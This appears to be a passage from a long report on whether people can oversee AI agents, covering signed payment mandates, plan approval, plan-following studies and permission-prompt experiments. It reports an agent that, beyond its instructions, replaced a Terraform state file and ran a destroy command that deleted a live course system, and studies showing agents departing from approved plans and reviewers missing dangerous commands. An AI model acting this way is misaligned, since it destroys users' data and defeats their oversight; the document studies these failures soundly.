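Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one. The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the duplicates and that removing them this way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop it.

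| Moment | Contents of the state file | Effect of the command |
|---|---|---|
| First plan on the new computer | Nothing | Create everything again |
| After the cancelled run | Duplicates | `terraform destroy` would delete duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the folder | The live course system | `terraform destroy` deleted the live system |

The agent's reasoning would have been sound a little earlier, when the state file listed the duplicates. After the file changed, the same command had a different effect, just as a button can do something different when an autopilot changes mode. Grigorev judged the agent's explanation, which didn't indicate that the file had changed.

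The setup mistake on the new laptop explains the duplicates better than the deletion, although Fortune (2026) says it led to the loss by causing the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. The first preview was misleading because the state file was missing. By the time of the deletion, the file correctly listed the live system, so an accurate preview would have included the course database, and Grigorev would probably have recognised it. But according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not wait for anyone to read the preview.

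The deletion also removed the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. AWS found another copy and restored it 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and for assuming that the backups were safe. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also moved the state file to shared storage, made backups that Terraform does not manage, and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.

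Deletion protection works even if nobody reads the preview. But Grigorev points out that someone can turn it off with a command. An agent with the same access could do that too.

### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is computed from a secret key and the exact content of a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that content and that nobody has altered it since. The signature cannot show that the signer understood the message, or even saw it. Designers of signing systems therefore aim for "what you see is what you sign", meaning the screen must show the same content that the key signs.

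On 21 February 2025, employees of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer to the intended destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Attackers had altered the web interface they were using, which came from another company, Safe, so their valid signatures approved a different transaction from the one on the screen. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the resulting theft to North Korea.

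Accounts differ on how much the signers could have done to catch the attack. Bybit said after the investigation that the attackers had "totally" deceived the signers. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM said that they signed without checking the full details on the separate hardware device that holds their keys. The device's screen helps because an attacker who controls the website does not automatically control the device. But the screen must also show something the signer can understand, and hardly anyone can judge a long string of letters and digits, even if it is accurate.

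Readable signing standards address this problem. On the Ethereum blockchain, a standard called EIP-712 gives each part of a message a name and a type, so a wallet can display "recipient" and "amount" instead of an unbroken string of characters. With another standard, ERC-7730, wallets use description files to present a program's operations in words. A wrong description would still mislead the signer, who also has to know whether the recipient's address is correct.

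### Signing limits instead of steps

Some blockchain services let users sign the result they will accept, also called an intent, instead of a particular transaction. Suppose a user signs "sell 1 unit for at least 3,000 before six o'clock". Competing firms, often called solvers, look for ways to fill the order. One finds a direct buyer at 3,010, and another gets 3,040 by trading through two exchanges. A program on the blockchain checks the final payment and rejects the trade if the user would receive less than 3,000. Any route that meets the limits is valid, including one that nobody thought of when the user signed.

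The user is safe if the signed limits allow only outcomes the user would accept and the system enforces those limits. The user does not have to predict or understand the route. Judging whether 3,000 is an acceptable price is much easier than following a trade through two exchanges.

Limits of this kind rule out unacceptable outcomes but do not guarantee a good one. If the market price has risen to 3,400, a sale at 3,000 is still valid, and the user depends on competition between solvers to get more. The limits must also cover everything that matters, since a user who forgets to specify the currency could receive 3,000 units of something nearly worthless. Real systems therefore require the currency, but no form can include every circumstance a user might care about.

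### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping agents. It centres on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, explains that a checkout mandate covers what to buy and a payment mandate covers how to pay. A mandate is open while it contains only limits, and closed once it authorises a specific purchase.

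If the user is present, they can approve the final basket directly. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes how an agent buys something while the user is away:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the agent drafts open mandates with limits.
2. An approval screen shows the limits to the user, confirms the user's identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates.
3. The user leaves, and the agent puts together a basket. The merchant signs the final contents and price.
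4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key. The open mandates name this key, so another agent cannot use them.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the limits, and the merchant checks the basket.
6. If a limit remains unresolved, either of them can bring the user back to approve the final purchase.

In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows an agent to spend up to $200 at a single merchant, with permission that expires after an hour. The agent makes a $199 purchase. The check compares the amount with the maximum, confirms that the currencies match, and looks for the merchant on the allowed list, so a $201 payment would fail regardless of the agent's reasons.

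The protocol's main specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires deterministic code to perform these checks, so the same inputs always give the same result. It also forbids the approval screen from using a language model, which keeps the agent from rewording the limits as the user approves them. Attackers could still tamper with the screen, as they did in the Bybit theft without using a language model.

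The specification doesn't say how the agent should turn a request such as "running shoes like my last pair, under $200" into limits. The payment mandate would accept a $199 pair in the wrong size, because it deals only with the payment. A condition on size would have to be in the checkout mandate, and the user would have to notice if it was missing. Amounts can also be misread, because the specification defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives it as 100.50 in one example.

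A limit on total spending is harder to enforce, because each purchase has to be checked against earlier ones. Two $600 purchases would exceed a $1,000 budget even though each is within it. AP2 requires whoever checks the budget to track earlier payments. In a 2026 draft, EMVCo, which manages the specifications for card payments, proposed a shared record of users' intents, partly to handle recurring purchases and cumulative budgets.

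### Where payment mandates stand

AP2 is still at an early stage. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The alliance is still developing specifications, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which lets banks and merchants check independently what a user approved. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a related standard for online shopping, makes AP2 an optional extension that works only if both the business and the shopping platform support it.

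Agents have begun making real purchases. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee using Verifiable Intent. In a separate pilot in Singapore, a business set limits on what its agent could buy, and the payment system was designed to enforce them. These reports show that the technology can complete a purchase, but they provide little evidence about whether shoppers notice a missing limit on the approval screen.

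In October 2026, American Express published a framework in which the customer approves the agent's record of the instructions, and that record determines what the agent's payment credential can be used for (The Paypers, *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*). The framework had no live integrations at publication (ABC Money, *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked*, 2026). American Express also plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, but says that claims may not be available when the intent is subjective, giving "best" and "really nice" as examples. Computers have no agreed way to check whether a hotel meets such a description, as they can with a price limit of $200 a night.

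### What an agent with general computer access lacks

A network verifier, Terraform and a payment mandate have four features that make checking possible. An agent that can type any command into a computer lacks most of them:

| | Network verifier | Terraform | AP2 payment mandate | Agent with general access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | Addresses, ports, allow or block | Defined types of cloud resource | Eight defined kinds of limit | Any command, including new programs |
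| Repeatable translation | Same rules give the same proof | Same files and cloud conditions give the same plan | Same mandate and purchase give the same verdict | Same request may lead to different commands |
| Computed preview | Packets that would get through | Things to create, change or delete | Limits on the approval screen | Only for commands that offer a dry run |
| Enforced limits | Firewall rules | Deletion protection | Checks by merchants and payment companies | Only those set by the computer or an outside service |

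Results are repeatable only after a person or a language model has translated the request into a formal language. Either can misinterpret phrases such as "guests", "the duplicates" or "shoes like my last pair", but someone can inspect the translation before it takes effect.

An agent with general access can get some of these features from its tools. Git offers a dry run for commands that change a server, so an agent can find out which branches a command would delete before running it. There is no comparable preview of the whole job, only a plan in the agent's own words. Programs that check an agent's commands one at a time have to handle an open-ended set of possible commands.

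Giving an agent general access can also undermine a good preview. In Grigorev's case, Terraform had a fixed vocabulary and could compute exactly what a command would delete. But the agent could also unpack files, and when it did, it replaced the record that calculation depended on.

Enforced limits are the easiest of the four features to restore, as long as the agent cannot change them. Many Git servers let an administrator block the deletion of certain branches. If the agent's account cannot change that setting, the agent cannot delete those branches, however it interprets "old". A user who can accept losing all the other branches does not need to predict which ones the agent will delete.

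Someone still has to know which branches need protection. Limits are also harder to write for broad tasks. "At least 3,000" covers most of what a seller wants from a sale, but no short list of limits does the same for "improve our website". With tight limits, the agent may have to stop and ask before ordinary edits, while loose limits can allow it to delete a page that customers rely on.

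## Does seeing an agent's plan tell the user what it will do?

Many agents can show the user a plan before they change anything. *Agent mode and Plan mode*, documentation from the data-management software company Snowflake, describes a typical arrangement. In agent mode, the agent starts work as soon as it receives a task. In plan mode, it can read files, search documentation and ask questions, but cannot modify files. It drafts a structured plan, which the user reviews and approves before the agent writes any code. Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* describes a similar mode, in which Claude is limited to read-only tools and presents a plan before carrying it out.

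With the request to "clean up old branches", plan approval might go like this:

1. The agent lists the branches on the server and reads the project's rules. It may ask what "old" means.
2. It drafts a plan: select the merged branches that nobody has touched for three months, delete them, and report back.
3. The user accepts the plan, edits it, or rejects it with a comment.
4. Once the user accepts, the agent can make changes again, and it issues its tool calls one after another.

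The restriction to reading is a safeguard, because the agent cannot delete anything while the user considers the plan. But the agent has not yet written the commands, so the plan is a prediction in words rather than a computed preview like Terraform's. An agent that has already listed the branches could name the 14 it intends to delete, which gives the user much more information than "delete the old ones". It would still have to write a command that deletes exactly those 14.

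### He and colleagues' six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a flawed one. The analysis covered 248 people recruited online, who worked with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The agent carried out six tasks in a simulation, and its plans for three of them were flawed.

About half the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent worked. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the actions:

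| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust barely depended on whether the plan was correct. He et al. suspect the plans were too plausible. All the plans had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

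But the last column shows that the plan's quality did not reliably predict the outcome. The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, but the agent still usually got a correct result, so the people who trusted the plan were not foolish. The trip plan had no flaw, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Across the study, the agent produced a wrong result in 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan. In about half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action.

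The currency task shows how hard it can be to find a flaw in a plan by reading it. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan mentioned both trades but put them under a single main step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions". The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent bought the euros and never made the other trade. To fix this, a participant had to split the step in two. The tutorial had explained that each main step produces one action, but a reader who forgot this would see nothing missing from the plan. Even in the groups that could edit the plan, only 10% and 13% of runs ended correctly.

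Editing a plan could also make results worse. In the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, 95% and 89% of runs succeeded in the two groups that could not edit it, compared with 75% and 82% in the two that could. People who edited plans found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plan. Letting people correct individual actions helped in the trip task, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan. Neither editing plans nor correcting actions consistently improved results across the six tasks.

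The success rates are dated, because current models would write fewer flawed plans and carry out good ones more reliably. The rule of one action per step was also specific to this agent. The finding about trust may last longer, because it concerns how people read plans. But the researchers gave participants their goals and paid them a bonus of £0.05 for each good plan or correct result. Someone about to exchange their own money might read more carefully.

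### Why users reject 39% of plans

People who use Claude for their own work reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single actions.

That is plausible, since a plan describes the job in terms the user can relate to their goal, while a permission prompt may show a command they don't understand. But users may also reject a plan that contains no error, because they realise they want something else or a smaller job. Anthropic does not report the reasons for rejections. The two rates also come from different kinds of decision, since one plan can cover an afternoon's work, while many permission prompts concern harmless commands that nobody has reason to refuse.

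Even if every rejected plan contained a mistake, the figure would not show how many mistaken plans users approved. To measure that, researchers would have to plant errors in plans, as Anthropic has done with single commands. Rejecting a plan after a change of mind is still useful, because the agent has not yet changed any files. Plan approval may therefore help people work out what they want more than it helps them detect what the agent will get wrong.

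### Do agents follow the plans they write?

A user who approves a good plan also needs the agent to follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared plans with actions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Each model wrote a plan, which then became part of the input for an agent that chose one action at a time. Nothing forced the agent to follow the plan.

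A program checked whether the agent followed the plan in each run. To pass, the agent had to carry out every step the program could check, in the order given, though it could do other things in between. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug and then did everything else in order, so it passed. It would have failed if it had skipped cleaning the mug, even if it had done every other step in order.

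The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agents kept to their plans, from the lowest of the three models to the highest:

| Tasks (test suite) | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated housework (ALFWorld) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 | 4–11 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 | 0–4 |
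| Using websites (WebArena) | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 | 5–33 |

In their abstract, Oota and colleagues report a range of 22% to 45% for the first three test suites, but their table includes a lower value, 12.1% for Gemma on the software tasks, so 12% to 45% is more accurate. For WebArena, they report 65.6% to 69.1% in the text but 42.2% to 67.9% in the table. Some figures for long plans come from very few runs.

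Part of the decline is expected, because a longer plan gives the agent more chances to depart from it. An agent with an independent 85% chance of keeping to each step would follow an entire five-step plan in 44% of runs and an entire seven-step plan in 32%. The drop on the housework tasks was steeper. Each run was also limited to 24 actions, so an agent with a long plan may have run out of actions before finishing it.

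It isn't always clear whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the housework runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa was only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The disagreement also suggests that users may struggle to tell whether an agent followed its plan, because these judges could see the whole plan and every action in plain words, such as "take mug 1 from countertop 2".

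All three models that Oota and colleagues tested were also weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may follow their plans more often.

### Good and bad reasons to leave a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported software bugs. The agents' standard instructions set out a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, correct the code, and check the correction. The plan came from these instructions, so the agent had not written it and no user had approved it. The paper describes the plan as "only advisory".

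Agents may drift from the plan partly because it competes with everything else in the input. Error messages and file contents accumulate during the job, and the agent chooses each action based mostly on what has just happened. Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rate of all four models tested, which fits this explanation.

Other departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test that reproduces the bug when the problem was easy and the bug report showed where to look, but it followed the plan more closely on hard problems. When the researchers told agents to correct the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce it first, which usually worked better for it. Agents could also do worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan.

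An agent that learns something new may be right to change course. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) proposes a grading method under which an agent can earn full marks by following a revised plan exactly, if replanning was necessary. This is a fair way to grade an agent's competence, but a user who approved the original plan has not approved the revision and may not know it exists.

### Making the plan binding

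Oota and colleagues also built software that enforced the plan. In the simplest version, the agent had to follow a fixed plan without changing it. Other versions revised the remaining steps after each result, divided the job into subgoals for separate workers, or carried out up to four different plans and picked the best attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed:

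| How the agent used a plan | Housework | WebArena | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| Plan as advice | 48.0 | 47.2 | 36.0 |
| Fixed plan, enforced | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| Subgoals for separate workers | 84.0 | 53.7 | 44.2 |
| Best of up to four plans | 91.8 | 58.0 | 40.0 |

A plan that served only as advice made little difference. Oota and colleagues emphasise an improvement from 48% to 92% on housework, which comes from the version that tries several plans. Extra attempts explain only part of it, since an agent without a plan reached just 53% with three attempts and the same method of choosing between them. But trying several plans requires a world that can be reset between attempts, such as a simulated kitchen. A user cannot have an agent delete branches in four different ways and keep the best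 result.

The enforced fixed plan is closest to what users might think they are approving. It helped with housework but hurt on WebArena, where the agent had to respond to whatever the websites returned. But the evidence that fixed plans adapt poorly is mixed. With the other two models, enforcing a fixed plan on WebArena changed the success rate by less than three percentage points, and on the software tasks both models did better with a fixed plan than with one they revised after each step.

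Enforcement kept the steps in order but did not ensure that the agent finished them. On the software tasks, DeepSeek completed every step of its fixed plan in only 1% of cases, although it fixed the bug in about 37%. Another language model graded the housework plans, but its grades had almost no relation to which tasks succeeded.

A user can either hold the agent to its plan or leave it room to react. Suppose the user approves a list of 14 branches, and the server lets the agent delete only those. The user can check every name beforehand, but if a colleague starts working on one of the branches an hour later, an agent strictly bound to the plan will delete it anyway. An agent that treats the list as advice might notice the new work and spare the branch, or it might delete three more branches because they look old. The agent could stop and ask before each departure from the plan, but on a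 long job the user might then have to answer many questions.

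## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Even after approving a plan, a user may have to answer a permission prompt before each action runs. In early 2026, Claude Code still asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Suppose an agent that is cleaning up old branches asks to run this command:

`git push origin --delete retry-handling payment-form`

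The user needs to know enough Git to see that the command deletes two branches from the server. They also need to know how that would affect this project, where a colleague may still be working on the payment form, and to check whether these are the branches they meant by "old branches". Someone who knows Git well but joined the project last week could still approve a harmful deletion.

Even an expert can learn very little from reading some commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents use file systems, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but, if approved, runs whatever code that file contains. In the study, problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31, the approval prompt did not give them enough information to decide.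 Some reports had both problems.

The evidence that an action is dangerous may also be several steps back. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, imagine a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows, and nothing in the prompt shows this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also points out that users have to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.

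### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported the largest test of permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with an agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

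The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The company reports how often the two disagreed as well, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
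| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier could each have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more prompts. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking fastest all along, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Some may have already had a habit of approving prompts, and others may not have understood the command.

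The 13.6% may not hold for ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and knew less about which files mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic was also justifying a product change. Its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

The comparison also lacks a false-alarm rate, the share of safe commands that the testers and the classifier would each have stopped. A program that blocked every command would be useless, yet it would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic had published a low false-alarm rate for the classifier in March, but that was for an earlier version tested on different commands.

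Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented on Anthropic's results the day after they appeared. He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

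Even with these reservations, the gap is very large. If ordinary users working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss more than half of them.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The high rate could mean that many people click without reading, as Anthropic infers, or that nearly all the actions are safe, in which case even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

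If a user answers 10,000 approval prompts a year and one in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, 10 will be dangerous. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has published the true rate.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 13.6%, approves 97% overall | 8.6 | 298.6 | 97% |

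The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who never reads differ by a tenth of a percentage point. The reviewer who matches Anthropic's figures approves less often than either, but still lets through between eight and nine of the 10 dangerous commands on average. If catches are independent, this reviewer has about a 23% chance (0.864¹⁰) of catching none all year.

That reviewer also refuses about 300 prompts, only one or two of which are for dangerous commands. Many of the other refusals may be sensible, since a command can be harmless but unwanted. An approval rate therefore cannot show whether people refuse the right commands. The researchers in Anthropic's experiment could check this because they knew which command was dangerous.

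Users' settings are better evidence of how they feel about the prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Anthropic's Claude Code users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off, so without an automated check, many people would have had no check at all.

### Habituation to security warnings

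Long before agents existed, researchers studied a similar problem with security warnings called habituation, in which people respond less to something as it keeps happening. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), using brain scans, eye tracking and a field experiment in which people received permission warnings for three weeks. The experiment's length is a strength because a single laboratory session can't show how a habit develops.

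Users heeded the warnings substantially less often as the three weeks went on. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. According to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a summary from the researchers' university, slight changes in appearance led users to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

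People can also get used to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-scan study, found that people who get used to routine notifications also respond less to security warnings. This can happen even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making warnings look different from notifications, or requiring a different response to them, reduced the effect.

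Users seem likely to stop paying attention to permission prompts, because a request to run a harmless test can look much like a request to delete a database. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed. A different colour or an extra step for deletions might get more users to stop and read, but it would not help them understand the command, and a program would first have to recognise that the command deletes something.

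### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

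About three quarters of survey respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, they should pay more attention to a dangerous deletion than to an average prompt. But these are self-reports, and people who read a request carefully may still miss the danger.

Developers who carefully review the code that agents write may still approve agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant.

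Knowing about the risks was associated with less caution. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, and the association remained. The data are self-reports from volunteers and can't show what caused the difference.

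### Would fewer prompts help?

Asking people to approve fewer actions might make them safer if their attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a model of a reviewer who tires, in which a system that asks about more actions can end up less safe. Microsoft is one of the companies with a similar view in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach a human reviewer.

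Anthropic's figures suggest that the gain may be limited. Even if testers gave every prompt the attention they gave early in a session, they would still miss about eight of the 10 dangerous commands in the example above. Someone who saw only a few prompts a month might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared different numbers of approval prompts in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those seven included buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading recent bank transactions.

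People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through, and people had to approve only the other 10, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested ones, so fewer prompts did not help people catch them.

A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when prompted. They received 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only 39.6% of the unrequested actions. Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead were ones participants had approved when prompted. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

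Approving an unrequested action is not always a mistake. In the group that saw every prompt, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which a real traveller might want. The participants also had none of their own money or files at risk. They answered 18 prompts in about two minutes, which is too short to show much fatigue.

These people refused a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did, although they had no professional software background. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, which makes people more suspicious, and a travel purchase differs from a shell command. But the prompts also described each action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved, which may have made the actions easier to judge.

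### Clearer prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of clearer prompts more directly. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, and each person approved or refused 12 actions, half of them unsafe. Each group saw a different kind of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
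| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the auditor's file, the last version combined the relevant steps into a short statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The statement left out that this broke the user's rule, so the user still had to make that judgement.

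Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the version that stated the consequence did 7.9 percentage points better than the log (95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse). When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe actions with either version.

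People also refused slightly more of the safe actions as the prompts became more detailed, so some of the gain may reflect general caution. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to read every one. A user who sees one dangerous command in 1,000 has much less reason to keep reading. The study also didn't have anyone answer prompts for weeks.

Clearer prompts also take longer to answer. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 prompts a year would take about 92 hours, compared with 45 hours for the short descriptions. Few people would put up with this, so detailed prompts make sense only if they are rare. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of prompts is not enough alone, and those of Hossain and colleagues suggest that better prompts can help. The most useful test would combine fewer and better prompts in real projects where dangerous actions are rare.

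Users also care about when they are asked to approve actions. *When Should Users Check?* tested confirmations in the middle of a task with 48 people. Salerno and colleagues report that participants preferred these to a single check at the end. The timing people prefer may differ from the timing that helps them notice mistakes.

### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Code would by default stop asking users about each action. From 14 August, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in "auto mode", in which the classifier approves or blocks actions. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and developers who use Claude through its programming interface still had to turn the mode on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change that. If the classifier blocks three actions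 in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic also supported the change with data from real use. It looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

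Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It claims in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This saves users time, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice that the agent has misunderstood the job. An approval prompt can reveal such a misunderstanding even when the command is harmless.

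On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The data it had published were for Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are probably less able than programmers to read a command, so they may lose little when the prompts disappear. But they also ask for different things, and the experiment does not show how well the classifier handles actions such as emailing the wrong person or cancelling many meetings.

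Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems that customers depend on. In March, it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment did not measure how many people check that carefully or how many dangerous commands they catch. The average tester missed more than six in seven dangerous commands, so Anthropic's advice to review actions protects only people who review far more carefully than the testers did.

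## Can users tell afterwards whether the agent did what they asked?

When an agent finishes a job, the user has three kinds of evidence about what happened. The final message is the agent's summary, such as "I deleted 14 old branches." The trace is the record of steps, explanations and screenshots that the agent shows the user. The third kind is the state of the world after the job, in this case the branches that remain on the server.

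The agent's final message, the trace and the server's state can disagree. For example, the delete command in the trace may name 15 branches, but the server may have refused to delete two of them. When they disagree, the server's state is correct, but the user may still need the trace or the final message to find out which branches are gone. The trace and the message help only if they are accurate and the user reads them correctly.

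### A pizza order with a missing item

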